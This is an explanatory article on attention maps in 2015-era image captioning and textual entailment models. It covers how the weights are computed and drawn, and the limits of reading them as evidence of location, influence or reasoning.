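# Attention maps in image captioning and textual entailment as early interpretability tools, and the limits of what they showed

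## What is an attention map, and what can one be taken to show?

An attention map is a picture of the weights that a neural network gave to different parts of its input, such as regions of a photograph or words of a sentence, while computing an output. The weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the map shows them as light and dark patches over the photograph or as shaded squares beside the words. Two papers made these maps popular in 2015. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) presented a network that writes captions for photographs, and *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention* (Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2015) presented one that judges whether one sentence follows from another.

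A neural network's learning is stored in a very large set of numbers that nobody chose by hand, and inspecting them one by one explains very little. Attention maps were appealing because they gave researchers a picture that appeared to show which part of the input mattered. They became an early tool of interpretability, the field that tries to find out why networks produce the outputs they do, and researchers have argued ever since about how much the maps explain.

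### Feature maps and hidden states

Networks for images usually begin with convolution. The computer lays a small grid of numbers, the kernel, over one corner of the image, multiplies each number by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then slides the kernel along and repeats the calculation. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) gives a small example in which a 3 by 3 kernel fits onto a 4 by 4 image in four places, so the sums form a 2 by 2 grid, called a feature map. A layer applies many kernels and stacks the resulting maps, so each position in the grid has a list of numbers, a vector, describing the patch of image around it. Between layers, pooling shrinks the grid, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block.

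An attention map can be drawn because the grid keeps the layout of the photograph, so the vector at the top left describes the top left of the picture. A plain network that takes in the pixels as one long list does not keep this layout. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* points out that one could scramble the pixels of every image in the same fixed way, retrain such a network, and get the same accuracy.

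Sentences vary in length and their word order matters, so they need a different design. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary in a vector called the hidden state, which it recomputes at each step from the new word and the previous hidden state. In practice, the hidden state tends to lose information about earlier words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "The flights the airline was canceling were full", where "were" has to agree with "flights" even though the singular noun "airline" comes between them. The LSTM (long short-term memory) network eases this problem by adding a second vector for longer storage and a set of gates. The gates are learned multipliers, usually close to 0 or 1, that control what the network erases from storage, what it adds, and what it passes on to the hidden state.

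### The bottleneck in machine translation

Attention in its present form comes from translation. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) used two LSTMs in a row, an arrangement called an encoder-decoder. The encoder processes the source sentence and produces a single vector of fixed size. The decoder generates the output from that vector word by word, with each word depending on the ones before it.

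A six-word sentence and a sixty-word sentence get a vector of the same size. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014) warned that a network might therefore have to "sacrifice" some of a sentence's important topics to keep others. According to *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014), such systems handled sentences of up to about 20 words well but had difficulty with longer ones. It proposed cutting a long sentence into clauses and translating them one at a time.

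Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, got rid of the single vector instead. Their encoder keeps one vector for every source word, and the decoder computes a new weighted average of these vectors before producing each word of the translation. Jurafsky and Martin credit the basic idea to Alex Graves, who used a soft weighting of inputs to generate handwriting in 2013, and say that Bahdanau and colleagues extended it and named it "attention".

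Attention improved English-to-French translation. With training sentences of up to 50 words, the fixed-vector network scored 17.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and the network with attention scored 26.8. A version with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words still scored 21.5. Attention's advantage grew with sentence length. One test sentence defined an admitting privilege as a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The fixed-vector network translated the opening correctly but then strayed from the meaning, ending with a French phrase about the state of his health.

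### Computing the weights

*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) shows that the calculation has the same three steps whether the vectors come from an image grid or a sentence.

1. Score each position. The network compares the decoder's current hidden state with the vector at each position *j* and produces a score *e*ⱼ. Bahdanau and colleagues used a small neural network for this; a simpler method multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products.
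2. Turn the scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total: αⱼ = exp(*e*ⱼ) / (exp(*e*₁) + … + exp(*e*ₙ)).
3. Take the weighted average of the position vectors **h**: **c** = α₁**h**₁ + … + αₙ**h**ₙ. The result **c** is the context vector, which goes on to the rest of the model.

Suppose the decoder is about to write the French word "zone" as part of a translation of "European Economic Area". Let the scores be 2 for "Area", 1 for "Economic" and 0 for "European". (The phrase comes from Bahdanau and colleagues; the numbers are invented.) The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing by that total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the vectors for the three words are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the context vector is

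0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1) = (0.76, 0.33).

Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but nothing else changes.

When looking at a finished map, it is easy to forget that the weights are relative. They always add up to the same total, even when no part of the input is much use. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would have given exactly the same weights in this example. It is also easy to forget that a position's contribution depends on both its weight and the vector the weight multiplies. If the vector for "European" had been (10, 10), it would have added 0.9 to each entry of the context vector, more than "Area" adds to either, although the weight on "Area" is over seven times larger.

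The network learns its scoring function along with its other parameters from pairs of sentences and their translations, without labels showing which words correspond. Training favors attention weights that help predict the next word. This version, which averages over all positions, is soft attention. Hard attention uses the weights as probabilities and samples a single position.

### From weights to a picture

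Bahdanau and colleagues already printed their weights as a grid, with the English words along one side, the French words along the other, and each square shaded from black for 0 to white for 1. In the invented example, the row for "zone" would hold one light square, one dark grey one and one that is nearly black. In the real grids, most of the weight lay along the diagonal, since English and French put most words in a similar order. "European Economic Area" was an exception. There, "zone" lined up with "Area", and the next French words lined up with "Economic" and then "European", as French grammar requires. They published only four examples, one they chose and three drawn at random from medium-length test sentences without unknown words, but a translator would recognise the grids as word alignments.

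Showing the weights on a photograph takes one more step, because the grid of weights is much coarser than the image. Xu and colleagues had a 14 by 14 grid for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so they enlarged the grid by a factor of sixteen, blurred it to remove the hard edges and laid it over the photograph, with white for high weights. The smooth glow around a frisbee or a dog in these pictures comes partly from the blur, since the network's own grid had only 196 weights.

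Attention weights are part of the calculation that produced the output. They are the exact shares used in the average, and anyone with the model and the input can recompute them. Many other methods for explaining a network estimate the importance of each input after the fact, and those estimates can be wrong. The dispute over attention weights is about what can be concluded from them.

### Three claims

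People have drawn at least three different conclusions from attention maps, often from the same picture.

The location claim is that the weights fall on the thing a word names, or where a person would look. Xu and colleagues made this claim when they wrote that their network's alignments agree very strongly with human intuition. Testing it requires a record of where the thing is or where people look, such as annotators' outlines of objects or eye-tracking data, and enough images that a few well-chosen ones can't determine the result. It also requires a baseline, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and a map that always highlighted the middle would score fairly well.

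The influence claim is that the highlighted input determined the output. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a weight reflects the "importance" of a source position in generating the next word, and Brauwers and Frasincar call each weight a direct indication of importance. This is a claim about cause and effect inside the network, so comparing the map with where people look cannot establish it. Researchers have to intervene by masking the highlighted region to see whether the output changes (ablation), swapping in other weights to see whether the prediction stays the same, or calculating how strongly the output responds to a very small change in each input (gradient importance).

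An attention map can correctly locate the object a word names without showing what led the network to choose that word. The decoder uses its hidden state and the word it has just produced as well as the context vector. After "a man standing on a beach with a", a captioning network might well write "surfboard" because of the preceding words alone, even if its attention weights are concentrated on the surfboard in the image. A network could also infer the word "boat" from the water around the boat, in which case a map that highlighted the water would show what influenced the word but would locate the boat poorly.

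The reasoning claim, that the pattern of weights shows the steps by which the model reached its answer, is the strongest. Rocktäschel and colleagues made a claim of this kind in their abstract, where they presented the attention weights as a demonstration that their model reasons over pairs of words and phrases. Supporting it requires more than evidence of influence. If a network classifies two sentences as contradictory by matching "blue" with "pink", then changing "pink" to "blue" should change the classification, and blocking the match should disrupt it. One would also have to rule out simpler routes to the same answer, such as guessing from one of the two sentences alone, because an attention map could show neatly matched words even if the model took such a route.

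### Plausible and faithful explanations

The three claims rest on a distinction between plausible and faithful explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked researchers to state openly. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be either one without the other, and they regard one that is plausible but unfaithful as possibly the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the program's actual grounds. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

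An attention map may also help users without showing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

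For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't already know how the model works, so they can only judge whether the explanation looks right to them. Labels that people supply in advance have a similar defect, because they record what a model should have used. By this standard, comparing attention maps with object outlines is a fair way to test the location claim but barely tests faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg do not exempt attention from testing just because it is built into the model. They argue that "inherently interpretable" remains a claim until someone has checked it.

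One recommendation is to treat heat maps, including attention maps, as claims about which inputs mattered, and to test those claims. If a map is right, erasing the inputs it ranks highest should change the decision, while erasing the lowest-ranked ones should not. Such tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe without endorsing. Language often violates it. For example, the meaning of "not bad" depends on the two words in combination, which a separate weight for each word cannot express.

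Other tests assume that two models which always make the same predictions must reason in the same way. On that assumption, if two such models have different attention maps, the maps are unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this makes it too easy to reject a method. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined search will always find a counterexample, and they think strict faithfulness will probably never be found. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but useless for answering questions.

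## How did captioning models produce attention maps, and what was concluded from them?

Xu and colleagues adapted the translation model of Bahdanau and colleagues, replacing the source sentence with a photograph. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of vectors, and an LSTM generates the caption one word at a time, using a new set of weights over the grid for each word. The published maps show only these weights. They leave out the other parts of the network that affect each word, and the term in the training objective that affects the weights themselves.

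### From photograph to grid

The encoder was VGG-19, a 19-layer network from Oxford pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. Xu and colleagues used it without changing its parameters. They scaled each photograph so that its shorter side was 256 pixels, then cropped a 224 by 224 square from the middle. Four pooling layers each halve the grid's width and height, reducing it from 224 by 224 to 14 by 14. The decoder receives a vector of 512 numbers for each of these 196 positions.

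Most earlier neural captioners used a single vector from the top of the convolutional network. This vector keeps the most prominent objects but may lose detail that a richer caption could use, and it has no spatial layout over which to spread attention weights. A lower layer keeps both the detail and the layout. Using it also made an object detector unnecessary. Other systems that matched words with image regions first ran a detector to propose candidate objects, whereas attention weights can fall on water or sky as well as on objects.

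After a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels shrinks to 341 by 256, the central square crop covers only about 57% of it. The people who wrote the training captions saw the whole photograph, so some captions presumably mention things outside the crop that the encoder never received, and no attention map can put the words for those things in the right place.

### From grid to word

At each step *t*, a small neural network scores every grid cell by combining the cell's vector **a**ᵢ with the LSTM's previous hidden state **h**ₜ₋₁. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, write the score out in full:

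*e*ₜᵢ = **w** · tanh(*A***a**ᵢ + *B***h**ₜ₋₁ + **b**)

Training sets the matrices *A* and *B* and the vectors **w** and **b**. The function tanh maps each entry to a value between −1 and 1. Softmax then gives the weights αₜᵢ, and averaging gives the context vector **c**ₜ, as in translation.

The LSTM next computes a new hidden state **h**ₜ from three inputs, namely the previous word, the previous hidden state and the context vector. An output layer uses the same kinds of information once more to score each of the 10,000 words in the vocabulary:

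word scores = *P*(**y**ₜ₋₁ + *Q***h**ₜ + *R***c**ₜ)

Here **y**ₜ₋₁ is a vector for the previous word, and *P*, *Q* and *R* are learned matrices. A final softmax turns the word scores into probabilities.

The network computes the attention weights before it generates the next word, so the map is the same whichever word it generates. The map for "clock" would have been identical if the network had generated "doughnut" instead. Xu and colleagues stress that where the network attends depends on the words already generated. This is true, but their equations imply a lag, because the hidden state used for scoring has not yet taken in the word just before. In "a woman holding a clock", the weights shown for "clock" come from a state that has taken in "a woman holding" but not the second "a".

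### Soft and hard attention

With soft attention, the whole calculation is smooth, so the model can be trained with ordinary backpropagation. This method computes how a small change in each parameter would change the error, and training then adjusts the parameters to reduce that error.

Hard attention picks a single cell at random, so backpropagation can't compute a gradient through the choice. Trying every sequence of cells is also infeasible, since a 12-word caption allows 196¹² of them, or about 3 × 10²⁷. Xu and colleagues instead used REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. The network samples a sequence of cells, and the reward is the log probability it then gives to the correct caption. Training makes the sampled cells more likely if the reward is above a running average of earlier rewards, and less likely if it is below. If the average is −30 and a sampled sequence has a reward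 of −25, for example, its cells become more probable, whether or not they contain the objects in the caption.

Estimates of this kind are noisy, and Xu and colleagues reduced the noise in two further ways. They added a term that favors spread-out probabilities, and for each image, with probability one half, they replaced the sampled cell with the weighted average. The "hard" model therefore used soft attention about half the time during training.

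When a hard attention model actually samples, the cells it doesn't pick contribute nothing to that word's context vector, so the map matches the calculation more closely than in the soft version. The soft version was simpler to train, and Xu and colleagues showed mathematically that it approximates an average over all the locations the hard version might have sampled.

### The gate

The soft model has one more component between the weights and the word. From the previous hidden state it computes a number β between 0 and 1, and multiplies the whole context vector by it:

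**c**ₜ = βₜ(αₜ₁**a**₁ + … + αₜ,₁₉₆**a**₁₉₆)

Xu and colleagues explain that this gate lets the decoder put more emphasis either on language modeling (predicting a word from the words around it) or on the image. They observed that β was larger when the decoder was describing an object, and that the weights fell more on objects with the gate in place.

The maps do not show the gate, β. A cell with a weight of 0.5 enters the context vector with a factor of 0.45 if β is 0.9, but 0.05 if β is 0.1. The map looks the same in both cases, although in the second the gate has almost removed the image from the context vector. *caption.py*, the plotting script of a widely used reimplementation, computes the gate and applies it to the context vector, but stores and draws only the weights. Printing β beside each word would have taken almost no effort and shown readers which maps to take less seriously.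 Some later captioning papers did display a comparable quantity, the weight on a "visual sentinel" that stands for not using the image.

### A penalty that spreads attention

The softmax fixes the total weight for each word, but it does not control how much a single cell collects over a whole caption, so the decoder could ignore parts of the image from beginning to end. To discourage this, Xu and colleagues trained the soft model with what they call doubly stochastic regularization. Let *S*ᵢ be the total weight that cell *i* receives over all the words of the caption. Training then minimizes

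−log *p*(caption | image) + λ Σᵢ(1 − *S*ᵢ)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula pulls every cell's total towards 1, but no ordinary caption can get there. Twelve words have 12 units of weight to distribute over 196 cells, an average of 12/196, or about 0.06 per cell. Multiplying out the square gives a clearer view of what the penalty does:

Σᵢ(1 − *S*ᵢ)² = 196 − 2 × 12 + Σᵢ*S*ᵢ² = 172 + Σᵢ*S*ᵢ²

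The 172 depends only on the length of the caption, so training cannot change it. Training can only reduce the sum of squares, which is smallest when every cell receives the same total of about 0.06. Any target other than 1 would favor the same even spread.

| How a 12-word caption distributes its weights | Penalty (before multiplying by λ) |
|---|---|
| All words on the same single cell | 316 |
| Each word on a different cell | 184 |
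| All words spread evenly over the same 16 cells | 181 |
| Each word spread evenly over 16 cells of its own | 172.75 |
| Every word spread evenly over all 196 cells | 172.73 |

The last two rows are almost equal because the penalty barely depends on whether each map is compact or diffuse, as long as the caption as a whole covers the image. But the penalty is about 8 points higher when twelve words share one patch of 16 cells than when each word has its own patch. In the published figures, the bright area moves across the photograph as the sentence unfolds. Some of this movement may come from the penalty, so it is weaker evidence that the network is following the scene than it appears. How much comes from the penalty depends on λ and on how strongly the words themselves are tied to particular regions.

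The penalty could also make the maps misleading when the gate value β is close to 0. The weights then hardly affect the next word, so the network can place them anywhere with little effect on its prediction. At a word such as "with", it could reduce the penalty by putting weight on a stretch of sky that no other word needs. Xu and colleagues did not examine whether this happens, but the possibility is a good reason not to read much into the maps for function words.

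They reported that the penalty raised their BLEU scores and led to richer captions, but gave no figures for a model trained without it. The benefit does not seem to be general. *Temporal Attention Model for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) tried the same term in translation and found no improvement over its baseline. *CORAL8* (2019), a captioning system for medical images, kept the penalty and added two terms that encourage different patterns. One rewards a large gap between the highest weight and the average, and the other rewards variation in the weights from word to word. Designers can evidently make maps broader, sharper or more varied by changing the training objective, so a sharp map is weak evidence that the network needed only one small region if the network was trained to produce sharp maps.

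### Drawing the map

Xu and colleagues enlarged the maps by a factor of sixteen because each cell in the encoder's 14 by 14 grid corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels in the cropped photograph. They added the blur to imitate each cell's receptive field, the area of the photograph that its vector draws on, which is much larger than the block. They called the results "rough visualizations", a caution that people tend to omit when they reproduce the pictures.

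Brightness is harder to interpret than position. *caption.py*, whose plotting function is adapted from the authors' notebook, sets no fixed brightness scale, so the plotting library stretches each map over the full range from black to white. With 196 cells, even attention gives each cell a weight of about 0.005. A map whose weights run only from 0.004 to 0.006 would therefore show as much contrast as one that puts half the weight on a single cell. White marks the highest weight for a given word, so brightness does not show which of two maps has the stronger attention. The script also enlarges the maps by 24 instead of 16 and lets the user turn off smoothing, which leaves the weights unchanged but makes the same output look noticeably different.

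### Ways around the displayed weights

Before generating the first word, the network averages all 196 cell vectors, which gives the same context vector as perfectly even attention. Two small networks use this average to set the LSTM's initial hidden state and its longer-term storage. The decoder therefore receives a summary of the entire photograph before there is any attention map, and the LSTM can carry that summary forward to every later word.

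Tanti (2019), in *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models*, calls this kind of entry "init-inject" and points out that it makes the recurrent state hold both the image and the beginning of the description. In "par-inject", the model receives image information alongside each word. Attention is a version of par-inject in which that information changes from step to step. Captioning models often combine init-inject and par-inject. A survey by Tanti and colleagues, *Where to put the Image in an Image Caption Generator* (2017), includes a model that set the initial state from the image and also supplied attributes, properties recognized in the image, with every word.

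A recurrent network can produce competent captions even when it receives all the visual information before writing the first word. Google's captioner worked this way, without attention. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) reports a BLEU-4 score of 27.7 for it on the COCO photographs, and 32.1 after further tuning. We cannot infer from this result how much Xu and colleagues' decoder relied on its own initial state, because Google's captioner was a different network with a different encoder.

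Later in the caption, the hidden state also contains some information from earlier context vectors. If the weights fell on a surfboard while the network was writing "man", the LSTM may already contain information about the surfboard when the caption reaches "surfboard". The map for that word would then show what the network added at that step but not what it had already stored.

A model can also guess the next word from the words before it, since the opening "a man standing on a beach with a" already suggests a surfboard. Repetitive captions make such guesses easier, and Vinyals and colleagues found that 80% of their original system's best captions appeared word for word in its training data.

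The output layer adds its three inputs before the final softmax, so each word's score is the sum of three contributions.

| | Previous word | Hidden state | Context vector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surfboard | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| kite | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

"Surfboard" scores higher here, although the context vector favors "kite". If the direct contribution of the context vector were zero, "surfboard" would lead by more, 3.5 to 1.2. The map could still have a bright patch exactly on the surfboard. In the real network, the current context vector also has some influence on the hidden state, so separating the routes takes an experiment on the trained model, which Xu and colleagues did not run.

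### What the scores measured

Xu and colleagues tested their captions on Flickr8k and Flickr30k, which have about 8,000 and 30,000 photographs, and on COCO, which had 82,783. They scored the captions with BLEU-4, which counts overlapping sequences of up to four words, and METEOR, which also counts synonyms and related word forms as matches. The log-bilinear model in the table is an earlier neural captioner without attention.

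| | Log-bilinear | Google | Soft attention | Hard attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k, BLEU-4 | 17.7 | – | 19.5 | 21.3 |
| Flickr30k, BLEU-4 | 17.1 | 18.3 | 19.1 | 19.9 |
| COCO, BLEU-4 | 24.3 | 24.6 | 24.3 | 25.0 |
| Flickr8k, METEOR | 17.31 | – | 18.93 | 20.30 |
| Flickr30k, METEOR | 16.88 | – | 18.49 | 18.46 |
| COCO, METEOR | 20.03 | – | 23.90 | 23.04 |

Xu and colleagues concluded that their results validated the usefulness of attention. On COCO, the largest dataset, the BLEU-4 evidence for this is weak. Soft attention tied with the log-bilinear model, and hard attention beat Google's system by 0.4 points. The METEOR gain is much larger, but Xu and colleagues guessed that it had to do with their regularization and lower-level image features. They also noted that comparisons were complicated because Google had combined several networks and split the data differently, and research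 groups used different image encoders. Such differences can easily change scores by more than the gaps in the table. Vinyals and colleagues gained 2 BLEU-4 points just from a better image network, and more than 2 from considering fewer candidate sentences at a time.

The table doesn't include the same captioner without attention. Rennie and colleagues came closer to that comparison a year later by training captioners with and without attention on features from the same image network, ResNet-101. Attention improved the scores modestly. With standard training, their two models without attention scored 29.6 and 30.0 on BLEU-4, and both scored 25.2 on METEOR. Their simplified attention model, which feeds the context vector into only one part of the LSTM, scored 31.3 on BLEU-4 and 26.0 on METEOR. The version closest to Xu and colleagues' design scored 30.0 and 25.9, though its standard training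 had been cut short.

Rennie and colleagues also thought that attention helped more with unusual scenes. One test photograph showed a boat in an odd place, beside a building. Their models without attention produced captions about bicycles, scooters and statues. The attention models first described a blue umbrella, and produced "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building" only after additional training that directly optimized a caption score. One photograph is weak evidence, but if the pattern held over many such scenes, it would suggest that attention makes a captioner rely less on familiar combinations of objects. That bears on the influence claim more than an average BLEU score does.

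Human judges rated an ensemble of Xu and colleagues' models in the 2015 COCO captioning challenge. They found 26.2% of its captions as good as or better than a human's, compared with 27.3% for Google's system, which did not use attention. The attention model shared third place, and its captions scored highest for detail among the top five systems. It ranked lower on automatic measures, placing eighth on CIDEr, which gives more credit for matching informative phrases, and ninth on BLEU. BLEU is a questionable measure of caption quality, since it ranked the human captions thirteenth of sixteen.

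These numbers are now outdated. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision*, place attention driven by recurrent networks in the first of four phases. The latest phase is self-attention, in which the parts of an image or sentence attend to one another. Albadarneh, Hammo and Al-Kadi (2025), in *Attention-Based Transformer Models for Image Captioning Across Languages*, credit transformers, the networks built around self-attention, with large improvements in captioning. Even a decisive win in 2015 would have shown only that attention made captions better. A component can improve a network's output without giving people a readable account of how the network produced it.

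### What the pictures were taken to show

The main evidence for interpretability was visual. In their abstract, Xu and colleagues say their visualizations show that the model learns "to fix its gaze on salient objects" while it generates the corresponding words, and their project page compares this to human visual fixation. Both statements describe where the model attends in terms of eyes, which suggests more selectivity than the mechanism provides. A person who fixates on a dog gets little detail from the rest of the scene, whereas soft attention mixes in every cell of the image to some degree, and the initial state already contains a summary of them all.

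Three of the paper's authors went further in a review published the same year, *Describing Multimedia Content using Attention-based Encoder–Decoder Networks* (Cho, Courville and Bengio, 2015). They wrote that attention allows people to "directly inspect the internal working" of the whole model. They also stated the influence claim as a statistical fact, writing that the size of a weight "highly correlates" with how predictive the corresponding region is for the output, but they gave no correlation coefficient and described no experiment that measured how predictive a region was. As support, they pointed to a grid of weights from a translation model. When they called the captioner "highly interpretable", they pointed to a figure with a few photographs.

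Xu and colleagues considered the maps especially useful for understanding mistakes, because they could give a sense of why the network had gone wrong. In one example, the soft-attention model produced the caption "A woman holding a clock in her hand," while the hard-attention model described the woman in the same photograph as holding a doughnut. Doughnuts and clock faces are both round, so if the bright patch lies on a round object near her hand, a natural explanation is that the network found the right object but misidentified it because of its shape.

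That explanation may well be correct, but the map supplies only part of it. The weights don't show what the cell vectors contained or which of their 512 numbers favored "clock". The viewer, who knows what clocks and doughnuts look like, infers that roundness was to blame. To test this, one could replace the object with a square one, or cover it up and see whether the model still produces "clock" from the words "holding a" alone.

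Another mistaken caption is "A man wearing a hat and a hat on a skateboard." The repetition looks more like a fault in how the decoder generates language than a visual error. Recurrent networks sometimes get stuck repeating words, and "wearing a hat and a" is likely to be followed by another item of clothing. A map for the second "hat" with a bright patch on the man's head would be consistent with that explanation, but also with the network having detected the same hat twice. Since the weights are only relative, some part of the map for "skateboard" will be bright whether or not the photograph contains one, and a viewer will probably find something there that could pass for a skateboard.

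The appendix has maps for about a dozen photographs, each captioned by both models. For one photograph, the hard-attention model described a giraffe in a field and the soft-attention model described a large white bird in a forest. Attention on the animal would look sensible under either caption. A map can correctly locate the subject of the sentence even when the network misidentifies it, and seeing a sensible map may make people trust the wrong word more.

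Xu and colleagues did not explain how they chose their photographs. One figure is titled "Examples of attending to the correct object", so its images were included because the maps had succeeded. Such a selection shows that good maps occur, but not how often. COCO came with outlines of the objects in its photographs, so it was already possible in 2015 to count how often the maps fell on the correct object. Xu and colleagues reported no such count, and other researchers later compared captioning maps with marked objects.

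## How did entailment classifiers produce word-to-word maps, and what was concluded from them?

The entailment classifier of Rocktäschel and colleagues outputs a single label for a pair of sentences, and its attention map is a grid linking the words of one sentence to the words of the other. Because the classifier computes the whole grid before making one decision, it is harder to tell which part of the map the decision depended on than it is with a captioner, which has a separate map for each word it produces.

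### The task and its data

In natural language inference, also known as recognizing textual entailment, a classifier decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, presented a dataset big enough to train neural networks for this task, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). They took captions from Flickr30k, one of the collections on which Xu and colleagues tested their captioner, and showed them to paid workers without the photographs. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions gave these examples for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

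| Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

About 2,500 workers produced some 570,000 pairs. Premises average about 14 words and hypotheses about 8. For a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%.

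SNLI's labels assume that both sentences describe the same photograph. Bowman and colleagues point out that "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences describe the same event. Under SNLI's assumption, a worker who reads about a dog can write about a cat and count that as a contradiction. A mismatch between two words is therefore stronger evidence for the label than it would be in most other text.

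Even so, matching words solves only part of the task. Bowman (2016), in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, examined 100 random test pairs by hand. In 28, a word in either the premise or the hypothesis could reasonably be matched with a word in the other that it entailed or contradicted. In 47, the label depended on world knowledge, for example that making a snow angel involves playing in snow. A pair could fall into both groups.

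### From one vector to a grid of weights

The LSTM that Bowman and colleagues trained on SNLI encoded each sentence separately as a vector, and a classifier compared the two vectors. Rocktäschel and colleagues connected the sentences earlier, using a method they called conditional encoding. One LSTM processes the premise. A second LSTM starts with the first one's final cell state (its longer-term memory) and processes the hypothesis, and the classifier receives only the second LSTM's last hidden state. When the second LSTM reaches "couch", it already has some information about dogs running through a field, so it can track whether each new word fits the premise. But all its information about the premise comes through one vector, the same bottleneck that Bahdanau and colleagues had removed from translation.

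Their first attention model removes it in much the same way. The network keeps the hidden state from every word of the premise. After the last word of the hypothesis, it computes attention over these states once, using the second LSTM's final hidden state to score them. This gives one row of weights for the whole sentence pair. In the example with the couch, a high weight on "running" would not show whether the match was with "sitting", "couch" or the hypothesis as a whole.

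The word-by-word model computes a new row after each word of the hypothesis. Let **p**ⱼ be the hidden state after premise word *j*, **h**ₜ the hidden state after hypothesis word *t*, and **r**ₜ a running summary of the premise. For a premise of *n* words and a hypothesis of *m* words, the steps are:

1. Score each premise word: *e*ₜⱼ = **w** · tanh(*A***p**ⱼ + *B***h**ₜ + *C***r**ₜ₋₁)
2. Turn the scores into weights αₜ₁, …, αₜₙ with softmax
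3. Update the summary: **r**ₜ = αₜ₁**p**₁ + … + αₜₙ**p**ₙ + tanh(*D***r**ₜ₋₁)
4. After the last word, combine the summary with the last hidden state: **s** = tanh(*E***r**ₘ + *F***h**ₘ)

The classifier chooses a label from **s**. Training sets the vector **w** and the matrices *A* to *F*.

Step 2 produces the map, which is a grid of 8 rows and 14 columns for a hypothesis of 8 words and a premise of 14. The weights in each row add up to 1, but the columns have no fixed total, so a premise word can receive weight from several hypothesis words or almost no weight from any of them. The rows don't have the lag of the captioning maps, because **h**ₜ already includes hypothesis word *t*.

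Step 3 makes the grid harder to interpret than it looks. The classifier receives only the final summary **r**ₘ. The weighted average for the last hypothesis word enters that summary directly, while the average for any earlier word passes through the matrix *D* and the tanh function once for every word that follows. To see what this can do, replace the vectors by single numbers, set *D* to 0.5, and suppose that the weighted averages for a three-word hypothesis are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. (All these numbers are invented.) Starting from zero, the summaries are:

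*r*₁ = 0.8

*r*₂ = 0.2 + tanh(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.58

*r*₃ = 0.1 + tanh(0.5 × 0.58) = 0.38

If the first average had been 0 instead of 0.8, the final summary would have been 0.20. The first row's 0.8 therefore adds only 0.18 to the summary, while the last row's 0.1 is added in full. A trained network has large matrices and may preserve early information much better than this. But the published grid displays every row with equal prominence and doesn't show how much of each row's information remained when the network made its decision.

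### What the accuracies imply

The scores below are the percentages of SNLI test pairs that each model labelled correctly.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separate encoding with an LSTM (Bowman and colleagues) | 77.6 |
| Classifier with hand-designed word features (Bowman and colleagues) | 78.2 |
| Conditional encoding | 80.9 |
| Conditional encoding, larger hidden state | 81.4 |
| Attention from the last hidden state only | 82.3 |
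| Word-by-word attention | 83.5 |
| Word-by-word attention, two-way | 83.2 |

The largest improvement, 3.3 points, came from conditional encoding, which uses no attention. Some of that gain may have come from the word vectors rather than from connecting the sentences, because Rocktäschel and colleagues also used different pretrained vectors and kept them fixed during training. Attention from the last hidden state added 0.9 points to the better of the two conditional encoders, and word-by-word attention added another 1.2, or about 120 of the roughly 9,800 labelled test pairs.

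Rocktäschel and colleagues argued that the last gain came from checking individual words and phrases for entailment or contradiction. That may be right, but the word-by-word model also attends to the whole premise again at every step, which would ease the bottleneck even if the weights did not pick out matching words. A model that averaged the premise evenly at each step would have helped separate the two explanations, but they did not report one.

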